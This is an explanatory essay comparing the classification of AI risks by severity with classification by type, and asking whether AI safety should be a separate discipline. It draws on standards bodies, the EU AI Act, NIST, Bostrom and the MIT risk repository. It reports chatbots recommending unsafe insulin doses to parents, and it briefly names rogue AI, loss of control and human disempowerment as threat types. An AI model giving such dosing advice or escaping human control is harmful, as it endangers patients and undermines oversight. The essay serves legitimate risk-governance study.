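# Classifying AI risks by severity or by type, and whether AI safety needs its own discipline

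## The terms and the two questions

AI risk management means finding out how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm and making that harm less frequent or less severe. Companies that build AI models, hospitals and businesses that use them, regulators, standards bodies and academic researchers all do this work. They disagree on two questions. The first is whether to sort risks by severity or by type. The second is whether AI safety needs its own discipline or belongs to the designers, engineers and operators who already run the systems that AI goes into. Much of the disagreement comes from a few terms that people use loosely.

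### Hazard, harm and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering, the established profession that finds, analyses and controls hazards in engineered systems. A common reference is *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of product standards from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. Writers on AI generally add damage to rights and institutions, because an AI system can wrongly deny someone a loan without injuring anybody. A hazard is a condition or system state that can lead to harm, such as a frayed cable, even if nobody ever touches it.

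Severity is how large a harm is if it happens, likelihood is the chance that it happens, and risk combines the two. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk almost as the engineers do. Article 3(2) combines "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", but the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official list of the Act's definitions, does not define harm or hazard. In the United States, *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences.

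The one difference is that for NIST the consequences can be good as well as bad. Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, traces this to two traditions. The organisational tradition treats risk as whatever might help or hinder the organisation's own aims, while the product-safety tradition, which includes the EU Act, treats it as what a product might do to people. The two can lead to different management. For example, a company that watches only its own costs could miss that a technically sound and profitable chatbot is getting some of its users addicted.

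Neither definition includes a formula. Analysts often calculate risk as probability times severity, which requires a common unit for different harms. If one chatbot answer in a million kills someone and one in a hundred makes someone lose a night's sleep, the deaths rank first by severity, but they rank first by risk only if a death counts for more than 10,000 lost nights. Nearly everyone would agree that it does, but nobody knows how many unfair loan refusals would equal a death. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* raises the same problem with the EU Act, whose definition of risk implies numbers even though risks to fundamental rights call for qualitative judgement.

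The word "hazard" is also ambiguous. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI hazard" as an event in which the development or use of an AI system is potentially harmful, and an "AI incident" as one in which harm follows. An engineer would call the first a hazardous event and use "hazard" for the flaw that was already there. The ambiguity is worse in French. The IEC (2013), which sets standards for electrical technology, notes that *risque* can mean either the hazard or the risk.

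The same IEC entry lets people name a hazard by its origin or by the harm they expect from it, as in "drowning hazard". Lists of AI risk types use the same two approaches. A risk type is a category defined by a cause, such as misuse or malfunction, or by an area of harm, such as privacy or security, regardless of the size of the risk.

### One wrong dose, three labels

Suppose the parent of a child with type 1 diabetes types a high blood glucose reading into a chatbot and asks what to do, and the chatbot wrongly tells them to give insulin now. The child had insulin an hour ago. Rapid-acting insulin keeps lowering glucose for several hours, so the second dose adds to the effect of the first, and the child's blood sugar can fall dangerously low.

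Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, tested this case on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They wrote 120 simulated questions by pairing six glucose readings with 20 descriptions of a child, then counted the answers that recommended an immediate insulin dose without an adequate warning about insulin already in the body. The rate ranged from 34.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's consumer interface, which was tested on a sample of 50 questions. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed closely with a human annotator's. The failure was very rare when the question mentioned a recent dose or meal. The study measured a hazard rather than actual harm, since no child received insulin based on these answers.

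ISO/IEC break the likelihood of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 AI responses, 7.8% of the total. Clinicians appeared to follow the advice fully in 25 of those cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. So about one response in 22 was potentially harmful and apparently followed at least in part. The same model would carry a higher risk for a parent using it alone at home, with no clinician to catch its errors.

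Classified by cause, the wrong dose looks like a malfunction. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review backed by more than 30 nations and international organisations, puts misleading medical advice in that category, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The next step is for the developers to repair the system. Healey and colleagues want patient-facing systems to check for recent insulin before offering a correction dose.

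Yet *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, from the independent patient-safety organisation ECRI, classifies much the same problem as misuse. On this reading, people rely on a tool that nobody has validated for medical purposes, and it is up to users and hospitals to respond by training clinicians, setting up a governance committee and checking answers with a knowledgeable source. Both readings have some merit. Engineers have a category in between, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses that the supplier did not intend but could readily have predicted. More than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to an OpenAI analysis that ECRI cites, so a question about insulin is predictable. The choice of cause partly determines who is expected to fix the problem.

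Classified by area of harm, the wrong dose is a medication error, and health systems had people working on these errors long before chatbots. ECRI itself took over the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in 2020 to work on them. A pharmacist or diabetes nurse would next check the advice against clinical standards, a benchmark that the Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health-law centre at Harvard, also favours for chatbots' advice on drugs. For some substances, a lawyer is needed too. Dosing guidance on psilocybin, for example, might support licensed therapy in Oregon while the drug remains illegal under federal law.

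Classifying by severity means rating how badly the child could be hurt, from not at all to death. Clinicians are used to judging this separately from likelihood. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed 20 AI recommendations and found errors in 11. They rated the likelihood of harm as low in seven of the 11, and the possible extent of harm as severe or fatal in two. The sample is tiny, but it shows how the two ratings work. After a high severity rating, a manager with the authority to switch the service off decides whether it should keep running tonight. That decision may later pass to a regulator.

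One overdose gravely harms one child, but the same model may be answering thousands of families. The OECD lists the scope and scale of a harm separately from its severity. Someone who adds up the cases will call the flaw far more severe than someone who considers each case on its own, and the definition of severity alone does not settle who is right.

All three labels apply to the same event. The dispute over sorting is about which label people should file a risk under first, because the first label determines who sees the risk and what they are likely to do.

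### What people do with a classification

One use of classifying risks is to set priorities. NIST warns that trying to eliminate every risk can waste scarce resources, and advises organisations to give the highest risks the most urgent attention. Where severe harms are occurring or "catastrophic risks are present" (NIST gives no figure for "catastrophic"), it advises them to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage the risk. A type label is of little help in setting priorities, because an organisation that knows only that something is a medication error can't tell whether to deal with it before a leak of patient records.

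Classifying risks by type works better for assigning responsibility. NIST points out that the developers of a system often don't know how others will use it, so the developer and the hospital see different risks in the same model. The European Commission's list of definitions distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it under their own authority. A hospital that uses a dosing chatbot is a deployer, but the parent at home is not, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

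Choosing safeguards takes both kinds of label. Under ISO/IEC's guide, engineers should first design the hazard out, then add guards, and only then rely on information for the user. In the insulin case, the system might be designed so that it cannot recommend a correction dose until it has the time of the last one. A separate filter that blocks risky answers would be a guard, and a printed warning would be information. The guide puts warnings last because people may not follow them. Engineers need to know the cause to see which of these measures would work, and the severity and likelihood to judge how much protection is enough.

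The EU Act also ties legal duties to tiers of risk. In *Risk levels*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the rules get stricter as the risk rises, and lists customer service chatbots among applications without particular risks. Other duties depend on what has already happened. Providers of high-risk systems must report a "serious incident", which under Article 3(49) includes a death or serious harm to health, but also any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, with no requirement that the infringement be serious. The definition therefore uses severity for harm to health and type for infringements of rights.

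### What "discipline" can mean

The second question is harder to pin down, because "discipline" has at least three meanings in this debate.

The word "discipline" can mean a research community with shared questions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, use it for any "recognizably cohesive community of researchers" who study a subject, and they think it clear that AI safety already qualifies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is the sort of document such a community produces, with common priorities that range from testing systems to assessing whether people could lose control of them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that a field's boundaries also affect what researchers read, who works with whom, and which experts governments listen to when making policy.

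"Discipline" can also mean a profession, with its own methods and qualifications. Pharmacists, as in the dosing example, train and hold a licence that they can lose. Safety engineering has a recognisable method of identifying hazards, estimating how likely each one is, and then taking measures to reduce the risk. A research community can exist for decades without becoming a profession in this sense.

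A separate discipline can also mean a separate team in a company, with its own staff, budget and reporting line. NIST leans against such isolation. It advises building AI risk management into the wider management of the enterprise and treating AI risks alongside others such as cybersecurity and privacy.

People who seem to disagree about whether AI safety needs its own discipline are often talking about different things. A manager who follows NIST and gives AI risk to the existing risk office is not arguing against a research field with its own conferences. Showing that AI safety has its own research questions does not prove that a company needs a safety department, or that anyone should need a licence to work in the field.

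### How the two questions connect

In practice, answers to the two questions tend to be linked. People who focus on extreme severity have often used it to justify a separate field. They argue that if the worst outcome of AI could be the loss of human control over civilisation, specialists must deal with it because no existing profession has dealt with anything like it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini document how often researchers define AI safety by catastrophic harm from future systems, where "catastrophic" means large-scale, with no figure given. Sorting risks by type tends to favour leaving them to existing professions, because many types already fall to one. For example, pharmacists can handle a wrong dose, privacy lawyers a leaked record and the security team a break-in.

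How someone classifies AI risks does not determine whether they should want a new discipline. Safety engineers rate severity for ordinary products, including ones that can kill, and have not needed a new discipline for each. So a person can rank AI risks strictly by severity and leave the work to existing professions. Sorting by type can turn up a risk that no profession is ready to take on, such as loss of control over an AI system, and someone who began with types might then ask for a new field to deal with it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold another combination of views. They want AI safety to be a field, but one that covers bias and privacy as well as large-scale disasters, and they would judge each project by how well it reduces harm.

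## The case for sorting risks by severity

### Bostrom's grid

A scale for ranking risks by severity has to account for cases like a chatbot that gravely harms one child at a time but responds to thousands of families. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated scope, the number of people at risk, from intensity, how badly each would suffer. A harm is "endurable" if the victims can recover from it or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or irreversibly cripples their lives. Bostrom combined scope and intensity in a grid of six cells, filling five with examples and marking the last with an X.

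| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |

The X stands for existential risk, the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom treated probability as a third dimension of the grid. Other things equal, he considered a risk more serious if its probability was substantial and people could change it.

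*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, reproduces a later version of the grid with finer steps. The grid's scope extends beyond global harms to those that affect humanity for many generations, or for almost all future ones. Its severity runs from imperceptible (barely noticeable) through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. The insulin overdose is personal in scope, and its severity is endurable if the child recovers and crushing if the child dies. A thousand fatal overdoses scattered over fifty countries fit less well, unless children with diabetes count as a distinct group, which would make the harm local.

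Grey and Segerie sort AI risks into three levels of severity. Individual and local harms, such as self-driving car crashes, biased hiring and leaked personal data, already happen. Catastrophic harms affect about 10% of the world's population, but recovery is still possible. Humanity cannot recover from existential harms, such as advanced AI systems permanently disempowering it or helping to set up a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

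The 10% threshold needs careful interpretation. *Risk Decomposition*, an earlier version of the chapter, applied it to threats to the survival of 10% of the world's people, a far higher bar than affecting them. The 1918 flu killed 50 to 100 million people, roughly 3% to 6% of those then alive, so it meets the threshold only if people who fell ill are counted. One of Grey and Segerie's examples of catastrophic harm is a cyberattack that cripples a nation's financial systems. Such an attack would directly affect 10% of humanity only if the nation were India or China.

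### Why begin with the worst

Like NIST, Grey and Segerie want limited resources to go where they matter most, and they argue that knowing how severe each risk is helps with this. A risk's cause is a poor guide to its severity. *Risk Decomposition* points out that misuse, misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what people intended) and society-wide disruption can each lead to catastrophic or existential harm.

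*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of risk management for the most capable general-purpose AI, says that risk management helps allocate resources by ranking efforts to reduce risk. An enormous risk that nobody can influence might then deserve less money than a smaller one with a cheap fix. Bostrom's interest in whether people can change a risk's probability leads to much the same conclusion.

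Bostrom's main argument is that people cannot learn to handle existential risks by trial and error. They learned to handle dangerous animals, car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Bhopal that way because enough of them survived each time to do things differently, but nobody could do so after an existential disaster. He concludes that people must foresee new threats and bear the cost of prevention before the first disaster. He doubts that existing institutions will do this unprompted, since they grew out of experience with other kinds of risk. Markets may also provide too little protection, because everybody benefits from it whether or not they pay. Anyone who counts the welfare of future generations must also multiply the harm by a further factor, which depends on how heavily they discount the future.

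The child's death in the insulin case is also irreversible, but other people survive, and the developer can add a check for recent insulin before the next parent asks. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports a special class for harms after which nobody could correct the mistake, rather than a scale on which every larger harm outranks every smaller one.

Some critics object that this class makes the harms outside it seem less important. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, says Bostrom sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and leaves mass suffering short of extinction in a lesser category. Bostrom did write that a risk can be endurable without being acceptable, and he called a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade extremely horrible. But he also described even the worst disasters in history, from the viewpoint of humankind as a whole, as "mere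 ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Someone who divides a budget from that viewpoint has little reason to spend it on preventing such disasters. Grey and Segerie are more moderate, reporting that some researchers prioritize unlikely but very large harms, alongside work on current ones, because the large harms would be irreversible, and that people disagree about the balance.

### Counting expected deaths

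A common scale also makes it possible to compare very different harms. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, recommends sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm. The memo came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. Where possible, analysts would state the risk as an "X% chance of Y harm", with Y in lives, money or some other unit. Nuclear and aviation safety already work towards estimates of this kind.

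Expected harm is probability times severity. Suppose Risk A has a 50% chance of killing 100 people and Risk B has a 0.1% chance of killing 1 million. Risk A comes to 0.5 × 100, or 50 expected deaths, and Risk B to 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. By this measure B is 20 times as large, even though it has a 99.9% chance of killing nobody.

The same arithmetic helps a manager decide how to spend money. Halving the probability of A would save 25 expected deaths. Lowering the probability of B from 0.1% to 0.0975% would save as many, though probably no one could measure so small a change.

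All of this depends on the 0.1%. If A stays as it is and B's probability varies, the order changes.

| Probability of B | Expected deaths from B | Larger risk (A = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 | A |
| 0.001% | 10 | A |
| 0.005% | 50 | Equal |
| 0.01% | 100 | B |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | B |
| 1% | 10,000 | B |

The two risks are equal when B's probability is 50 ÷ 1,000,000, which is 0.005% or 1 in 20,000. Below that, A is the larger risk.

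A ranking by severity alone would put B first in every row, since a million deaths are more than 100. Caputo and colleagues weight severity by likelihood, so they would put A first in the top two rows. Irreversibility is no reason to put B first in those rows instead. A million deaths would be horrific, but they amount to just over 0.01% of humanity, and the survivors could learn from what went wrong.

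### The least-known number

Critics attack the method's strength, its ranking of risks, because the order of A and B can depend on the number people know least about. An accident that kills 100 people may have precedents that analysts can count. Bostrom concedes that most of the serious existential risks have none, so he uses the best current subjective estimate. People can be very confident in such estimates and still disagree. Bostrom reports that President Kennedy once put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even, while the mathematician John von Neumann, an architect of early US nuclear strategy, reportedly thought war was absolutely certain and expected it to kill everyone.

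Testing AI models is of limited help in assessing risk. Developers mostly run capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* states that these results "alone cannot express risk". Small changes in a question's wording can change the results. Testers may also give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have, which understates what it can do. Even a perfect test would not show how many people will try to misuse the model, how many will succeed and how much damage they will do.

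Caputo and colleagues concede that the error bars for some risks are unacceptably large. They still want numbers wherever modelling is possible, because people can use a model of the whole path from capability to harm to estimate the risk they are running and to see whether a safeguard makes the harm less likely or less severe. For the remaining uncertainty, they propose safety buffers, margins of error that keep a borderline system from being placed in too low a tier. The buffers would be wider in the higher tiers and where measurement is poorer.

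Suppose analysts put B's probability at 0.001% but think they could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Their central estimate gives 10 expected deaths and the top of their range gives 100, so a buffer that covers the whole range moves B above A. Averaging has a similar effect. For someone who thinks all six probabilities in the table are equally likely, B's expected deaths average about 1,860, and nine-tenths of that comes from the 1% row.

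This is prudent if 1% is a serious possibility. But it also means that a risk ranks higher when people know less about it, and that an advocate can change a ranking by persuading people to add one more row. The numbers are therefore most useful when analysts publish the range and the reasons for its upper end. People need to debate both, and a single figure for expected deaths hides them.

Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity suits the quantitative approach best. Analysts know roughly how much damage attacks did before AI, and existing reporting systems will pick up many new attacks. They also expect AI to exploit easy weaknesses before hard ones, so that minor harms give warning of major ones. The warning is useful only if capabilities rise slowly enough for people to act on it.

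### Lost rights and changing settings

Unlike risks A and B, deaths and unfair loan refusals can't be measured in the same unit. The Oxford memo says that damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment seems "inherently qualitative". The benefits of AI are hard to compare with its risks for the same reason. It is unclear, for instance, how to weigh a rise in national income against the lives that a terrorist attack using AI might take.

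When severity cannot be measured in numbers, the memo proposes defining the tiers with scenarios. Analysts describe a harmful outcome in full as the top tier, then assign partial versions of it to lower tiers. For AI-made disinformation, the top tier might be an election in which voters cannot tell any genuine recording from a fake, and a lower tier might be a few faked recordings that journalists expose within a day. If scenarios do not work either, analysts sort risks by capability instead.

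Scenario tiers can rank harms of one kind, but they can't be used to judge whether a ruined election is worse than a cyberattack that costs $10 billion, because each kind of harm has its own tiers. Somebody has to decide that the top tiers are equally bad, and that decision is political. A company that uses scenario tiers has in effect sorted its risks by type first and then by severity within each type, which weakens the claim that severity provides one scale for all risks.

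Severity also depends on where people use a system. Developers often assess a model early, but many harms appear only after other companies have built it into products that large numbers of people use. A tier based on the model alone could therefore be too high or too low. Caputo and colleagues want the analysis to cover users and attackers as well as the model, with governments supplying information that companies lack, such as what malicious groups can do. They would also repeat the classification from before training until after release. A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards could put it in a higher tier even if the model hasn't changed.

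Once a system has a tier, someone has to choose its safeguards. One option in the memo is a risk budget, under which a company may pick any combination of measures that brings the risk down to an acceptable level. If one filter cuts the risk by a tenth for $500,000 and another does the same for half the price, the company can buy the cheaper one. Regulators could instead make some measures compulsory at any cost, such as protection against theft of the model. Either way, someone must decide how much risk is acceptable, and a severity scale can only inform that decision. The memo recommends leaving it to governments and the public, because competition tempts companies to cut corners.

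### When moderate harms add up

Even with perfect numbers, a list that ranks events one at a time could miss a disaster that no single event causes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. On the decisive route, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, typically through the actions of an AI system far more capable than people. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, limits existential catastrophe to a single decisive event and rules out "any combination of events that is bad in sum".

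Her main example is set in 2040. AI-made disinformation has ruined public debate, criminals exploit poorly secured household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust any source of news cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same blackout after a terrible month.

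The story is less of a problem for severity sorting than it first appears. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would rank near the top of any list, so an analyst who sorted by severity would have worried about the trigger, but would have missed why the attack did so much damage.

In principle, a severity scale can include a harm's contribution to a later collapse. Suppose a disinformation campaign leads to 100 deaths and also raises the chance of a collapse that kills a million people by 0.01 percentage points. The second effect adds another 100 expected deaths, bringing the campaign's expected toll to 200. An analyst who knew both figures could still rank risks by expected harm. But the harms Kasirzadeh describes amplify each other. The campaign's second effect depends on how fragile the banks and power grids already are, so its score would change as they became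 more or less fragile, and a fixed list of separate risks could not capture this. She acknowledges that accumulative risks are harder to model mathematically than decisive ones and that nobody yet has good methods for combining them.

Kasirzadeh also answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but most of what it disrupted recovered, so it gives little support to the idea that a collapse would be permanent. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as an advantage because it makes the model more realistic, and she calls for monitoring and computer simulations. Until that research produces results,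 the accumulative route remains a plausible hypothesis with no estimated probability.

It already has some influence on how people classify risks. Grey and Segerie define systemic risks as those that arise as AI becomes part of wider social and economic systems, and divide them into decisive and accumulative risks. Bostrom himself had a category of "whimpers" for civilisations that lose what people value gradually but irrevocably. His grid classifies outcomes, so it can include slow disasters as easily as sudden ones. Problems arise when an organisation fills it in with single events.

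Kasirzadeh would manage the two routes differently. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies, each watching one sector and sharing its findings with the others, much as financial regulators look for trouble that could spread between banks. A body that watches only hospitals or only elections will mostly see moderate harms, so someone also has to assess their combined effect.

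## The case for sorting risks by type

Kasirzadeh describes two routes to the same collapse but would manage them differently. Agreeing with her means accepting the main argument for sorting by type, that two equally severe risks can need different work from different people. Accepting that argument is easier than agreeing on what counts as a type.

### Cause and domain

Sorting risks by cause means classifying them by who or what acted, whether the harm was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after the system's release. Sorting by domain means grouping them by the area harmed, such as jobs or public debate. If a person uses a chatbot to write fake news for political gain, the cause is a human acting on purpose after release, and the domain is the information that voters rely on.

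Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) reviewed existing lists of AI risks for *The AI Risk Repository* and found that some sort risks by broad cause and others by specific harm. They could not merge the two approaches. A broad cause such as "by mistake" is too vague to guide anyone on its own, and a list of specific harms doesn't explain how those harms come about. So the researchers built two taxonomies and classified risks under both.

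### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The Repository is a public database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland compiled from other people's lists of AI risks. Searches of academic databases and preprint servers, along with citations and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records. Reviewers screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their choices which papers to show them next, and stopped when they no longer found relevant ones. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts' later recommendations brought the total to 74 by December 2025.

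The team copied 1,725 risks from these 74 frameworks, keeping the original wording where they could. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) cites the same count. When the database launched in 2024, it held 777 risks from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

The total counts some risks more than once, because many frameworks list the same risk in different words. They also use the same word for different risks. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government spying on people. The team left out frameworks for a single sector, so a hospital would still need a specialist list for uses such as medical diagnostics.

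The causal taxonomy has three factors, and each risk gets one answer for each.

| Factor | Share of classified risks |
|---|---|
| Who or what acted | AI system 42%, human 38%, both together or unclear 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, unclear about 30% |
| Timing | Before release 13%, after release 62%, both or unclear 25% |

These percentages show what framework writers focus on, not where harm comes from. Slattery and colleagues worry that so much attention to released systems could hide threats that arise during development.

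The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, given here in slightly shortened form.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Leaking or inferring private information; security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
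| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
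| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

Several of these are not areas of harm. "Malicious actors" describes an intention, "competitive dynamics" is a pressure on developers, and a lack of transparency is a property of a system. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy covers hazards as well as harms. But including hazards puts causes back into a list that was supposed to leave them out, and this produces much of the overlap between its categories.

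### Three shorter schemes

Shorter schemes are easier to remember, and the three best known sort mostly by cause.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort risks to society as a whole by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were acting as one, and whether they acted deliberately. This gives six types. The first is "diffusion of responsibility", where no institution is mainly responsible. In the next three, an institution is mainly responsible. Either its technology has a bigger effect than it expected, the effect is worse than it expected, or the institution knows about the harm and carries on anyway. The last two types are weaponisation by criminals and by states.

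Critch and Russell borrowed their method from fault trees, which safety engineers draw by starting from a failure and branching into conditions that together cover every possibility. They admit that a taxonomy can cover every possibility and still be useless, as it would be if it sorted accidents by whether they fell on a prime-numbered day of the month. They think a useful taxonomy must also reveal new risks or point to helpful interventions.

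In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) name four sources of catastrophe. The cause is intentional in malicious use, structural in AI races, accidental in organisational risks, and internal to the AI system in rogue AIs. The paper uses "catastrophe" for outcomes such as engineered pandemics and human disempowerment, without specifying a death toll.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks, meaning risks from widespread use across society and not the EU's legal category, cover the labour market and human autonomy. The previous edition (2025) also had sections on the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition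 leaves these out, along with bias, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced capabilities, so the omission is not evidence that they have become less serious.

The schemes differ most over competition. Hendrycks and colleagues give AI races their own category. Critch and Russell would class a race with no single culprit as diffused responsibility. Bengio and colleagues have no category for races and discuss the pressure to put speed before safety in their chapter on risk management. The schemes also classify loss of control differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a separate source of catastrophe, while Bengio and colleagues put it next to ordinary unreliability, which makes it look more like something better engineering could fix.

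### Three blackouts

The strongest argument for sorting risks by cause is that the cause determines what would prevent the harm and who can do it. Suppose a week-long power cut during a heatwave kills 200 people. The number of deaths and the area of harm are the same in each of the following versions.

In one version, an extortion gang uses an AI model to write the malware that shuts down the grid. The model's developer could have blocked such requests or offered its most capable systems only to vetted users, and the police could have gone after the gang. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest similar measures against malicious use, including carefully targeted surveillance. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that a model that refuses every question about hacking also hampers the people defending networks.

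In another version, the grid operator's own AI agent misreads a faulty sensor and disconnects the wrong lines, with no attacker involved. Vetting users would not prevent this, because the user is the legitimate operator. The supplier and the operator need to test the agent on bad sensor data, limit what it can switch off, and give staff enough time to step in.

In the competitive version, every company's software does what its owner wanted. Power companies competing on price replace control-room staff with AI and cut their spare capacity, and any company that holds back loses customers. One hot evening their systems react to one another and the grid collapses. Something similar happened in finance in the "flash crash" of 2010, which Critch and Russell use as an example. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, though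 people were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

A more careful company could not have prevented this blackout alone. If it had kept its staff and spare capacity, it would have gone out of business and the others would have carried on. Critch and Russell propose new norms for all the companies, backed by regulators who can see how the companies' systems interact. In this case, a regulator could require every company to keep the same reserve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument about rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people across most intellectual work. Each side faces most of the dangers even if only its rival races, but its own conduct affects whether the rival does, so both have something to gain from cooperating.

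All three blackouts would have had the same severity rating. It would have helped in deciding how much to spend, but not in deciding whether to call the police, the software supplier or the energy regulator. Backup generators and cooling centres would have saved lives in all three cases, so the cause matters more for prevention than for limiting the damage.

A real incident can also have more than one type of cause. The gang might get in through a faulty agent that the company had installed to keep up with cheaper rivals. If the incident were given a single label, only one of the three parties would have to deal with it. In the Repository's causal taxonomy, the 21% of risks that fit neither "human" nor "AI" include those that arise between the two, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the division simplifies the way many risks arise.

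### No priorities, and two places for one bioweapon

A list of 24 subdomains is no more useful for setting priorities than a single type label. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture likelihood, severity or the interactions between risks. Bengio and colleagues also warn that including a risk does not necessarily mean it is likely or severe.

Counting mentions instead would measure how often people write about a subject. More than 75% of the frameworks in the Repository cover AI system safety, and only 3%, or two documents, cover the welfare of AI systems. Authors read each other's lists, so a risk that appeared in an influential early list will probably appear in many later ones, whether or not it belongs there.

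Categories also overlap. If an AI model gives a terrorist working instructions for a biological weapon, the case fits two of the Repository's subdomains. The subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm covers the use of AI to develop biological weapons. The "dangerous capabilities" subdomain covers AI systems whose abilities increase their potential to cause mass harm, and its definition includes weapons development among those abilities and malicious people among the possible causes. The wrong insulin dose could fit three categories, since it could go under false information, overreliance and unsafe use, or lack of robustness.

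The weapons subdomain is 4.2 in the paper but 4.3 on the Repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, where 4.2 is fraud. Two organisations that identify risks by number in the reports they exchange could therefore use the same number for different risks.

Overlap can cause practical problems if a company gives each heading to a different team. The team that tests models for dangerous capabilities and the misuse team may each assume that the other is handling bioweapons. Or both may count the risk, so that it appears twice in the company's totals. The Repository's coders avoided double counting by putting each risk in the most relevant subdomain. But one person usually made that choice, and nobody outside the team has formally tested whether other people would make the same one.

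*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the Repository's risks into the seven domains, and the model agreed with the human coders 83% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved misuse, misinformation or system safety. After looking at these more closely, the researchers thought they were not necessarily errors, because the risks fitted more than one domain. If about one risk in six can change domain depending on the coder, small differences between the domains' totals mean very little.

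Separating risks from the conditions that contribute to them would resolve much of the bioweapon problem. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of Bengio and colleagues' work, drew this distinction, calling conditions that contribute to several risks at once "cross-cutting risk factors". A model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen is one such condition. Safety engineers would call that knowledge a hazard and an attack one of its possible outcomes. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These developers were addressing the hazard before anyone had carried out an attack. The two teams would still have to coordinate, but each would know which part of the problem it was responsible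 for.

### Risks that arrive after the list

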